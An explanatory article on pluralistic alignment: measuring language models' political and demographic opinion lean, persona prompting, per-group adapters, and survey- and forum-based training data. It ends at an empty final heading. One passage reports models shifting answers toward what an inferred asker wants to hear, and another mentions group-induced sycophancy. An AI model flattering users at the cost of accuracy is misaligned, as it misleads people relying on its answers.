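# Training one language model to represent several social identities or viewpoints

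## What it means for one model to hold several viewpoints

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. Most people use one as a chatbot with a single manner and fairly consistent answers. The same program can also answer as members of particular groups would, such as American conservatives or liberals, Germans, or the parties in a parliament. Developers achieve this with methods ranging from a one-line written instruction to further training on what members of the group have written or told pollsters. Researchers classify this work as "pluralistic alignment"; alignment is the field's general term for making an AI system act in line with human intentions and values.

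Pew Research Center's *Bipartisan support for some gun proposals, stark partisan divisions on many others* (2017) reports that 76% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans in the US said the ease of obtaining guns legally contributes "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to gun violence. Suppose a model has to answer the same question once as a Democrat and once as a Republican. If it picks "a fair amount" both times, it misses the 37-point gap between the parties. If it picks "a great deal" for every Democrat and "not at all" for every Republican, it ignores the 39% of Republicans who see a connection and the roughly a quarter of Democrats who don't. Pew also asked about guns obtained illegally, and 88% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans said these contribute to gun violence, so a model that has only learned to give the parties different answers will get that question wrong.

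A group viewpoint is the opinions, values or way of speaking of a named set of people. Saying that a model "holds" a viewpoint is shorthand for saying that the model reproduces it. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) refers to model opinions only in this sense, since a model's answers reflect the people who wrote the training text, rated the outputs and designed the system.

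### How a model produces an answer

The program contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text from across the internet through the network for weeks or months to produce a "base model". In post-training, they refine the base model for use. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for the kinds of answers people prefer.

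Once training ends, the model's weights stay fixed. The prompt is all the text the model has when it answers, including the question, any instructions and any earlier conversation. From this text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. When a survey question offers answers labelled A to D, the first token is the answer, and a researcher can read the probabilities of the four letters directly.

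A prompt changes a model's answer without changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect persists even when the prompt doesn't mention the group. An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train for one purpose and switch on without changing the model's original weights.

### The lean of a model that nobody has instructed

A model with no instructions doesn't answer like an average member of the public, so the task of moving it toward each group doesn't start from the middle. The study by Santurkar and colleagues is still the usual reference for this claim, and its design has shaped much of the later work.

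"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" introduces OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls, on subjects from abortion to automation, with the answers and demographic details of thousands of respondents. The paper uses these to calculate how answers to each question were distributed among the US public as a whole and within each of 60 groups, defined by traits such as party, age, income and religion. It then puts the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with no other context, and converts the probabilities of the answer letters into a distribution, leaving out the option to refuse.

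Comparing two distributions takes some care, because survey answers come in an order. If every human says "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that says "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance (WD), the least total movement of probability along the scale that turns one distribution into the other. Their alignment score over a set of questions $Q$, each with $N$ answer choices, is

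$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two distributions. A score of 1 is a perfect match. In the example, with four choices, the model that says "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while the one that says "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

Each of the 60 groups was closer in opinion to the US public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. The base models came closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback came closest to liberal, educated and well-off people, who partly resemble the workers OpenAI had reported hiring to rate answers. Santurkar and colleagues do not name those workers as the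 cause, because the data behind the commercial models are not public. All nine models represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 for how well it matched very conservative respondents and 0.768 for very liberal ones. The later text-davinci-003, trained with human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.711. It leaned toward liberals but matched them less well than the base model had, which the phrase "liberal bias" leaves out. The match was worse because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, whereas people in real groups disagree among themselves. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no actual group of liberals has done.

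Those nine models are long out of date, but newer models still lean the same way. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave 1,540 Pew questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six answered more like Democrats than like Republicans on 57–63% of the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that most divide the parties. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found a similar pattern using role-play conversations. Seven of its eight models scored clearly on the liberal side, and the eighth, Grok, scored slightly to the right, though not by a statistically significant margin.

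Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence before each of the 500 most partisan questions, in which the asker says they are a conservative Republican and would like the model's view. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker was a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%. When asked who was probably asking the question without the added sentence, the models overwhelmingly named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked what that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured lean is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. They allow that the models may also have read the added sentence partly as an instruction, which seems right. The answers also had less room to move left because they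 already leaned that way. Whatever the explanation, the default lean is hard to treat as a fixed quantity that one could measure once and subtract.

The groups that models most resemble also vary by subject. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models with people on what counts as reasonable in legal settings, and finds that the models resemble older, white, male and more educated respondents. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), models rate texts in place of human annotators. Most of the post-trained models were closest to the youngest group, showed no lean by gender, and were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. Only the resemblance to more educated people recurs across these studies and in the feedback-trained OpenAI models of 2023. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) finds that current models are closer to opinion in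 the United States, Canada and Chile than to opinion in Myanmar or Egypt.

Most of this concerns short answers to set questions, and free writing can look different. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 issues from the 2026 Swedish election. GPT produced mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of them, while Grok mostly wrote in favour of the proposition on 50. The propositions pointed in various political directions, so the counts measure one-sidedness but not whether a model leans left or right.

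### Three aims that share the name pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) separates three answers to the question of what should replace the default if it is skewed. People had been treating these answers as one, and most later work uses the paper's terms.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question at once. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a sizeable part of the population would agree with it. On the gun question, the model might reply: "Many people think that if guns are easy to buy legally, more people will own them and more quarrels will involve them. Others think that criminals mostly get guns illegally, and that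 armed citizens deter crime." Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and if they decide badly, the model presents a fringe view as if it had comparable support to the others.

*Steerable pluralism* is the aim that a model can faithfully adopt whichever viewpoint it is asked to. Told to answer as a conservative gun owner, the model might reply, "The people doing the shooting mostly didn't buy their guns over a shop counter." *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a change in the output does not prove faithfulness, because naming Republicans in the prompt can change an answer without making it match what Republicans think.

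*Distributional pluralism* is the aim that a model give each answer in the same proportion as a population does. A single reply can't show whether a model meets this aim. If the model answers the gun question a hundred times as a Republican, about 39 replies should be "a great deal" or "a fair amount". For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a group $g$, the model's probabilities should satisfy $P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$, where $P_H$ is estimated from human respondents. One drawback is that the model will reproduce a harmful opinion as often as the population holds it. Another is that someone must choose the population, and the choice is far from obvious for a general chatbot with users everywhere.

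These aims can conflict. "Answer as a Republican" has no single faithful answer when Republicans split 39 to 61. A steerable model that always gives the majority view is flattening the group, which means giving it one typical answer where its members disagree. Some researchers accept this openly. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) score a model by how often it picks the group's most common answer, because a chat assistant takes one stance per conversation. They make no claim about the spread of opinion within the group, so a model could score perfectly on their measure and still be useless for simulating a poll.

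Ordinary post-training seems to make it harder for a model to match the distribution of views in a population. Pre-training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text, but training on human preferences does not. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on an international opinion survey. The distance between the model's answer distribution and that of US respondents, where 0 means identical, grew from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3.

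*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found the same on newer models and distinguished between answering as individuals and estimating a group's percentages. The study compared three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 Pew questions about economics. When the models answered as individual respondents in a free-form interview, the base model's collected answers were closer to the human spread in every comparison. The post-trained models gave repetitive answers and, when told to speak for a group, exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold. But they generally did better than the base models when asked for the percentages directly. So a model might correctly state that 39% of Republicans see a connection and still give the same answer in nearly every interview as a Republican.

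### Three ways to store the viewpoints

Whatever the aim, a group's viewpoint must come from the prompt, from weights that all the groups share, or from weights used only for that group.

| Arrangement | Stored | Trained | Selecting a viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate instructions (persona prompting) | One unchanged model and a short text for each group | Nothing | Put the group's text in the prompt |
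| Shared conditional model | One set of fine-tuned weights | The shared weights, on all groups' examples | Name the group in the prompt |
| Per-group adapters | One frozen model and a small add-on for each group | Each add-on, on its own group's examples | Switch on the group's adapter |

Adding a group takes a few lines of text with persona prompting, or a small separate training run with adapters. A shared model usually needs retraining, which may make it represent the existing groups less accurately.

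Zhao and colleagues tested the methods at both ends of the table, persona prompting and adapters, on 13 American groups. For persona prompting, they put one line naming the group before every conversation. They trained the adapters on between 13,500 and 28,170 preference pairs per group, where each pair is two answers to one question with one marked as better. The adapted models then answered prompts that did not mention the group. They do not consider the comparison fair, since a label carries far less information than thousands of examples.

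Some systems combine these arrangements. In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) first fine-tuned a whole model with a different prompt for each group. They then switched to a separate adapter for each group because they read the answers and found less overlap between groups with adapters. They moved to a larger base model at the same time, so the comparison is weak evidence that adapters reduce overlap. The final version still names the group's source forum in the prompt.

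### What people want such models for

Haller and colleagues built OpinionGPT to expose bias. They reasoned that every model carries the slant of whoever wrote its training answers, and that readers would see this better if they could compare the slants side by side. The demonstration covered 11 groups, using training answers from Reddit forums where only members of the group are supposed to reply. When asked for two reputable television news channels, the German version named ZDF and ARD, the American one CNN and Fox News, and the Middle Eastern one Al Jazeera and Al Arabiya. On stricter gun laws, the conservative version answered that it believed in more guns, while the Latin American one wished for any gun laws at all. Exposing bias in this way requires a vivid, recognisable voice for each group, but the answers don't need to match how common each opinion is within the group.

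Survey researchers need a model that can represent several viewpoints so that they can test a questionnaire on it before paying for respondents. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) lists pilot design, modelling of non-response and checks of coverage as legitimate uses. It rejects replacing respondents with a model, because under ordinary prompting a complete change of demographic identity moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their error.

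Political parties are in one respect easier to represent than demographic groups, because parties publish their positions. The models in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) learned the stances of German parties from the Wahl-O-Mat and of Swiss candidates from smartvote, two online tools that match voters with parties or candidates by comparing answers to policy questions. Such a model could summarise where each party stands on a new proposal. However, the models were less accurate for centrist and right-wing profiles than for others and had difficulty predicting neutral stances, and a summary that is more reliable for some parties than for others is a poor guide to an election.

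Another purpose is to serve users whose views the default answer ignores. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes pluralistic alignment as an alternative to a "Silicon Valley default" set of preferences, and Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model nobody can steer away from one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. This purpose has the largest potential audience but is also the most contested, partly because people may object to how a model represents them. Santurkar and colleagues, who did much to document the gap between models' default answers and users' views, warn that a model easily steered toward each user's group could deepen polarisation and build echo chambers. They ask developers to use OpinionQA as a probe, not as a score to maximise.

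## Choosing the groups and collecting their words

To make a model answer as conservatives would, a developer has to decide who counts as a conservative and then find a record of what those people think. If the record leaves some of them out, training on it can't teach the model their views.

### Who counts as a member

Most of the work described so far groups people by demographic labels recorded by pollsters, such as party, age, race or income. These labels are easy to collect and understand, but how well they predict a person's views depends on the subject. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained a model to predict how individuals would answer or rate something, once with their demographic details and once without, and tested it on people who weren't in the training data. The details clearly improved predictions on OpinionQA, where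 party affiliation is a strong predictor. On hate speech, toxic chatbot replies and other subjects, the improvement was generally small and not statistically significant. Grouping people by party therefore makes much more sense for questions about gun laws than for questions about which comments are offensive.

A second approach is to let people declare their own membership. Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums, has one called AskAGerman where only Germans are supposed to answer, so anyone who answers is claiming to be German. The claim is easy to fake, but unlike a ticked box on a poll, it comes with text the person chose to write.

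The third approach ignores identity and groups people who give similar answers. Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, did this with 18,339 OpinionQA respondents and 1,476 questions. They turned each answer into a number between 0 and 1, so that "worry a lot" became 0, "worry a little" 0.5 and "not worry at all" 1. The result is a large table with a row for each person, a column for each question and many blanks. They then applied collaborative filtering, the technique with which a film website guesses what a viewer will like from the ratings of viewers with similar taste. It gives each person $i$ a list of 16 numbers, $u_i$, and each question $j$ another list, $q_j$, and adjusts them all to minimise

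$$\sum_{(i,j)} \left(\langle u_i, q_j \rangle - r_{ij}\right)^2$$

$r_{ij}$ is the person's answer, and the sum leaves out unanswered questions. $\langle u_i, q_j \rangle$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. People who answer alike get similar lists. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the respondents into six groups, and the average list of each group became its "data-driven persona". A small extra network converts that list into an input that steers the language model.

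Two of the six clusters lean Republican, and they appear to disagree about legal immigration, though the percentages are suspect. In one, 73% gave a low priority to admitting more legal immigrants, while in the other 99% called it a top priority. A single Republican label would hide that split, if it is real. When asked whether easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, 85% of the whole population answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", according to the paper. That is too high to be consistent with the 76% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans in Pew's own report. The paper's figures are probably the method's predictions, including for people who never answered the question. The 99% cluster also picks the top option on the scale in all nine examples that the paper prints, whether the subject is immigration, gun forums or control over search data, which looks more like an artefact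 of the fitting than a shared outlook.

Li, Peris and colleagues report improvements of 57–77% over their baselines, but most of this gain doesn't come from how they grouped people. They compared trained steering toward each individual's own list with ordinary prompting. With GPT-J, for instance, the share of correct answers rose from 39.3% to 61.8%. When they used the same trained steering for both kinds of group, the six clusters beat six party groups by only 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Party labels are also available immediately, whereas a new person has to answer questions before being placed in a cluster. For people outside the training data, GPT-J got 41% right when given one of the person's answers and needed 20 to reach 55%, about what party groups achieved among the original respondents.

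Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues had more success with the same idea. They had a model write a short description of each person's values from that person's earlier ratings, took 100 of these descriptions as candidates, and matched each person to the one that best predicted their ratings. Sorting people into just two groups kept 60% of the useful information in their past ratings on the toxicity data and 51% on OpinionQA. With eight groups, predictions on both were about as good as with a separate description for each person. The groups also did better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. People can also read and dispute a written description, which they can't do with 16 numbers.

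Researchers can also group people by their behaviour instead of their answers. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) sorted social media users into 25 groups based on the posts they wrote, liked or shared. Counting likes includes people who read posts but never write any.

All such groups have the drawback of lacking familiar names. Users can't ask for cluster 4's view as they could ask for a conservative's, and the people in cluster 4 won't complain that a model misrepresents them because they don't know they are in it.

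### Stance, spread or manner of speech

The next decision is what the model should reproduce about the group. For example, a residents' association might have 100 members, of whom 55 say the town should close the harbour road to cars and 45 say it should not. A developer could build three different training sets and claim that each one represents the members.

| Target | Training examples for this question | What a perfectly trained model does |
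|---|---|---|
| Commonest stance | 100 answers, all in favour of closing | Favours closing every time |
| Spread of stances | 55 answers in favour, 45 against | Favours closing in about 55 of 100 replies |
| Manner of speech | Whatever members wrote about the road, in their own words | Sounds like a resident, with a mix of stances that depends on who wrote most |

The middle column determines the right-hand one because of how supervised fine-tuning works. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each example. If a share $s$ of the examples favours closing and the model gives that answer probability $p$, the average penalty is

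$$-s\log p - (1-s)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p = s$. A share of 1 teaches the model to favour closing always, and a share of 0.55 teaches it to do so 55% of the time.

When a corpus is collected for manner of speech, $s$ depends on who happens to write. Suppose the 45 opponents are angry and post three times each, while the 55 supporters post once. The corpus then holds 135 posts against the closure and 55 in favour, and the model will oppose the closure 71% of the time even though most of the group supports it. Its answers may still sound just like the group's ("try getting a pram down there on market day"). A developer who wants to match both the group's manner of speech and its spread of opinion has to count people instead of posts, for example by keeping one post from each member.

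Preference pairs raise a different problem. If the model is meant to learn the most common stance, every pair marks the answer in favour as better. If it is meant to learn the spread of views, 55 pairs mark that answer as better and 45 mark the opposing one. Without a record of who gave each preference, the 45 look like noise.

It isn't always easy to tell afterwards which target a developer chose. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues trained an adapter on each of their 25 groups and mixed the adapted models in two ways, one to match the full spread of human survey answers and the other to match only the most common answer. The two mixtures weighted the groups very differently, but with one base model they scored 17.08 and 17.05 on SimBench, which compares models' answer distributions with people's. The best single adapted model scored 14.60. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that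 a model reproduces the full spread of human answers.

### Where the words come from

Four kinds of source are in common use, and each leaves out different people.

| Source | What it supplies | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Community forums | Members' own words in large amounts | Members who don't post there, or whose posts win few votes |
| Named representatives | Official positions with a name and a date | Members who disagree with their leaders, and groups without a spokesperson |
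| Opinion polls | The share of people behind each answer | People who refuse pollsters, and groups too small for the sample |
| Text from another model | As much text as the developer wants | Anyone whom the model describes badly or not at all |

Representatives are the best source when the group is an organisation. A party's entry in a voting-advice tool is by definition the party's position, and Swiss candidates add comments in their own words. The entry is poor evidence of what the party's voters think, because they may like one policy and put up with the rest. Groups such as women or people over 65 have no official spokesperson, so a developer who uses an advocacy organisation to represent them is choosing which members' views to include.

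Pollsters try to reach people who would never volunteer an opinion, but multiple-choice answers contain no sentences to train on. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) use models to write sentences based on survey answers. They start from the Integrated Values Survey, which holds the answers of 156,658 people in 92 countries, mostly from face-to-face interviews. From each of 20 countries they took 100 respondents, chosen to match the population by sex, age and education. They kept the 41 of 59 question groups that were about what people ought to do, and dropped those about personal habits or the state of the world. For each person and question group, a model then wrote five everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the person's answers and one that doesn't. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs.

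The conversion kept most of the differences between countries. A simple classifier could identify which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the original survey answers and 78% of the time using the model-written replies, compared with 20% by guessing. For India, Agarwal and colleagues also made a dataset of the same size with the same procedure, but from invented personas instead of survey respondents. Training on the survey-based pairs cut the distance between a model's answers and India's profile in a separate study of cultural values by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for the invented personas. Even so, the models trained for different countries kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles. The sample also matches each population only on sex, age and education, so how well it represents religious and ethnic minorities is left to chance.

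Text that a model writes without survey data has a more serious problem. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues built 1,586 fictional Americans from census data to test pluralistic models. Census tables record age and income but not opinions, so the opinions have to come from somewhere else. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a model supplies the missing details. They created about a million personas in four versions. The simplest had only age, sex, race and state, sampled from census data. In the second, a model added facts such as income and occupation, and in the third it also added political affiliation and leisure tastes. The fourth was a free-form prose description.

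In simulated US presidential elections, the barest personas came closest to the real results, and each addition by the model moved the simulated electorate to the left. With Llama 3.1 70B, the prose personas produced a Democratic win in every state in 2024. The simulated 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted left, although the real results were probably in the training data. Richer personas also preferred environmentally friendly cars, liberal arts degrees and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. A developer who has a model add detail to make personas more lifelike thus replaces the real population with the model's idea of it, which in these simulations included too few conservatives.

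### The OpinionGPT corpus

For OpinionGPT's 11 groups, Haller and colleagues used an archive of Reddit's 20,000 most popular forums from 2005 to 2022. They found 91 that follow the same "AskX" pattern as AskAGerman and picked 13 by hand. Two of the groups each combine a male and a female forum, one for teenagers and the other for people over 30. The researchers used post titles as questions and the direct replies with the most upvotes (readers' votes of approval) as answers.

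They applied five filters:

1. They dropped posts that had images or no upvotes, that someone had later deleted, or that contained no usable question.
2. They dropped replies that quote other comments, since these make no sense alone.
3. They dropped anything longer than 75 words, to teach the model to answer briefly.
4. They dropped comments by people who had posted in several related forums, such as both AskALiberal and AskConservatives.
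5. They took the most upvoted posts from each forum, and the five most upvoted replies to each.

Haller and colleagues aimed for 20,000 pairs per group, and eight groups reached that number. Six of these each came from a single forum, while the teenagers and the over-30s each combined 10,000 pairs from each of two forums. The conservatives had 18,000 pairs, the "old people" 15,500 and the Germans 11,000. For forums that were too small, the team relaxed the last filter and accepted any post with at least one upvote, along with its top three replies.

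Upvotes mostly decide which replies are selected. Any reader can vote on Reddit, so the selected replies are the ones the forum's audience liked, and that audience includes people outside the group. In a group split 55 to 45, all five top replies could easily come from the larger side. The fourth filter removes some trolls and visitors, but it also removes people who are curious about the other side or sit between the two, which makes liberals and conservatives look further apart than they are. The 75-word limit works against people whose answers need qualification. All the text is in English, so the replies representing Germans come from those who choose to discuss Germany in English.

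Haller and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn readers to understand "Americans" as "Americans that post on Reddit", or even only those who post on that particular forum. They also point to the model's answer as a woman on stricter gun laws, which includes the words "I'm an Aussie" and praises Australia's rules. The answer for people over 30 has the same problem, since its speaker lives in "a liberal state" and is evidently American. Every woman who posts also has a nationality, an age and political views, and a model trained on posts labeled only as written by women learns all of these under that one label.

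### Recording who preferred each answer

Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, avoids some of these problems by hiring people and recording who they are. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Each person saw four replies to a prompt and chose the one they preferred. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a single prompt. For 44% of the comparisons, people also explained their choice.

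The larger change concerns the four replies, since people can only choose among the answers they are given and models tend to give the same answer four times. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", a model might give four secular replies, and the data would never show that many people wanted one that mentioned faith. Zhang and colleagues compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that the models' English replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. When they generated four replies independently, the set included one expressing traditional values 15% of the time on average. When they asked the model to write four replies together "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

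How the replies are generated affects what a model can learn from them. In a test on prompts from an earlier dataset, a model playing a judge who prefers traditional values labeled the pairs and scored the results. After training on pairs from independently drawn replies, a small Llama model beat its original version 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the pairs came from deliberately varied replies, it won 81% of the time.

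Paying people didn't produce a representative sample. People over 55 make up 12% of the American participants and 4% of the Indian ones, and many of them struggled with the software and needed help by video call. All participants needed some English to follow the instructions. Only 8% of the Americans had no education beyond secondary school. Zhang and colleagues provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance it by education and warn against treating it as fully representative. Their prepared prompts deliberately avoid politics, so the questions with the most overlapping answers are a poor source for partisan views.

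### Overlapping identities and small groups

A developer can't get the view of a conservative German woman by combining OpinionGPT's answers for conservatives, Germans and women. Its conservative answer on guns is that there should be more of them, while its German answer is that the speaker would never own one but is against a total ban. Neither answer shows what conservative Germans think, let alone conservative German women. Haller and colleagues list modeling "conservative Germans" as future work.

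Combining labels in a prompt also has limits. Rennard (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, finds that models simulate combined identities along only one or two dimensions, so adding a third or fourth trait may have little effect on the answers. Combining labels in the data helps a little. When Li, Peris and colleagues crossed party with religion to make 96 groups, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.5 points over party alone. This was more accurate than using their six clusters, but less accurate than using ten clusters based on answers.

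Some people don't fit the labels. In Community Alignment, between 16% and 31% of participants in each country said they don't think of themselves as left or right. In Italy, 31% said so and another 18% preferred not to answer, so a left–right division would leave out about half of the Italian participants. Clustering people by their answers assigns everyone to a group, even those who don't closely resemble any group.

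Each added label also shrinks the group. For a random sample of $n$ people, the 95% margin of error on a share $p$ is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With a 55–45 split and 100 respondents, the margin is 10 points either way, too wide to tell which side is the majority. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 380 people. Suppose half of a national poll's 1,200 respondents are women and 30% of those women are conservative. That leaves 180 conservative women and a margin of 7 points, still too wide to identify the majority in a 55–45 split. A sample of 100, like PLURAL's for each country, would include 15 conservative women, with a margin of 25 points. Community Alignment's 703 Brazilians include about two Indigenous people, too few to estimate the group's preferences.

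This problem is hard to see in forum corpora because their size is measured in posts. OpinionGPT's 11,000 German pairs might come from thousands of people or from a few hundred frequent posters, and the margin of error depends on the number of people.

A model also can't reliably fill in for missing respondents. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave models personas with several traits and compared their answers with US survey data. The personas did not clearly improve the results overall, and the distortions disproportionately affected a few questions and under-represented subgroups. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also cautions against replacing real surveys with simulated samples, particularly for groups that are scarce in the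 model's training data. These groups usually also have too few respondents in the polls, and the only dependable way to learn their views is to survey more of their members.

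## Giving each persona its own instructions, without training

In persona prompting, a developer describes a group to an existing model and asks for the group's answer, even without a survey or corpus for that group. To represent a parliament with six parties, the developer writes six descriptions and can revise any of them by editing a paragraph. The model's weights stay the same, so the method can only draw on what the model has already learned.

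### What the instructions can look like

Here is one invented persona in three forms:

| Form | Text placed before the question |
|---|---|
| One-line label | Answer as a 58-year-old Republican woman from rural Pennsylvania. |
| First-person biography | I'm 58 and I drive a school bus outside Bedford, Pennsylvania. I've voted Republican since 1988. My husband hunts and I don't. We keep two rifles in a locked cabinet, and my sister thinks that's two too many. |
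| Example answers | A 58-year-old Republican woman from rural Pennsylvania told a pollster that government does too much, and that private gun sales should require a background check. Answer the next question as she would. |

With only the label, the model has to fill in everything else about the woman. The biography supplies some of those details, but each one can change her answer about guns, so a developer who invents a detail such as the locked cabinet is partly choosing her opinion. Only the third form contains evidence of what such a person thinks, and it requires a survey.

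Real prompts often mix these forms. *Necessary for What?* (2026) includes one that lists an invented Pew respondent's region, education, income and religion as labelled fields, followed by her earlier answers. The examples can also describe a whole group, as in *Speak vs. Know* (2026), where the prompt contains up to five questions with the group's true distribution of answers to each. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), which tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries, found that examples from the group worked considerably better than the group's name.

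A backstory is a biography several paragraphs long. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, had base models write open-ended life stories. The stories improved the match with human answer distributions by up to 18% on three Pew surveys. *Anamnesis* (2026) turns the method into an open-source tool that estimates each narrator's demographics from the story, then selects stories to match a target population. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) produces longer stories through a simulated interview and has a model check them for consistency.

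### Why a description can work, and where it fails

Moon and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people wrote the text that models learn from. To predict how a forum post continues, a model has to infer from its opening what sort of person is writing. A persona at the start of a prompt uses this ability to make the words such a person would write more probable. The model may therefore have learned a good deal about how rural Republican women write, even if no developer ever collected their posts separately.

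If few members of a group write online, the model has little to draw on. If outsiders wrote most of the text about the group, a prompt that names the group may produce the outsiders' description instead of what members would say, which researchers call misportrayal. For example, a prompt that asks for the view of a Muslim woman in Belgium doesn't separate what Belgian Muslim women have written from what other people have written about them.

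### Whom a demographic label helps

The September 2026 study *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested whether naming a group brings a model's judgments closer to that group's. It used 23 models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, OLMo and Qwen families, made up of 11 base models, their post-trained versions and one other post-trained model. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were and how intimate Twitter posts were, each on a five-point scale. Each model rated every text without a profile and then with one. The study compared the models' ratings with 43,402 ratings from 971 people who had reported their gender, age, race and education. It used the same score as Santurkar and colleagues, in which 1 is a perfect match.

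Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models, and on average it helped with every group. Among the 12 post-trained models, five improved, five got worse and two stayed the same, for an average change close to zero. Profiles brought these models closer to White people, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, but further from Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss was 0.033, for Black annotators, whom the post-trained models matched better when the prompt didn't mention them. Naming an age group made no reliable difference.

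Most of the harm came from the offensiveness task, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women. On a five-point scale, a drop of 0.087 is the same as moving about a third of the model's probability one step further from the group's ratings. The next table shows what went wrong, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group named | How the group's offensiveness ratings differ from the average | How the label changed the post-trained models' ratings |
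|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators and produced a difference for women that isn't in the data. Both errors seem to reflect a stereotype about who takes offence.

The improved politeness scores can mislead, because most of the improvement came from correcting a general error and had little to do with the group. Without a profile, the models rated emails at 0.38 on average, while people rated them at 0.58, so almost anything that raised the models' ratings improved the score. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, yet naming them in the profile raised the models' ratings. Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed.

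The comparison uses only about six human ratings per text, and often only one is from a Black or Asian annotator. The loss for Black annotators remained when the study resampled the annotators. The base versions of the same models didn't show this split between groups, so post-training is the likely source.

The study also compared two ways of giving the model its profile. The main prompt used the wording "you are White". The alternative was a mock interview with a prewritten reply, "I am White", as if the model had described itself. For post-trained models, the interview version lowered the average effect by 0.020 and made the effect negative for all 16 groups, including those that the main prompt had helped. For base models, no group's result changed by more than 0.007.

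### How much the wording matters

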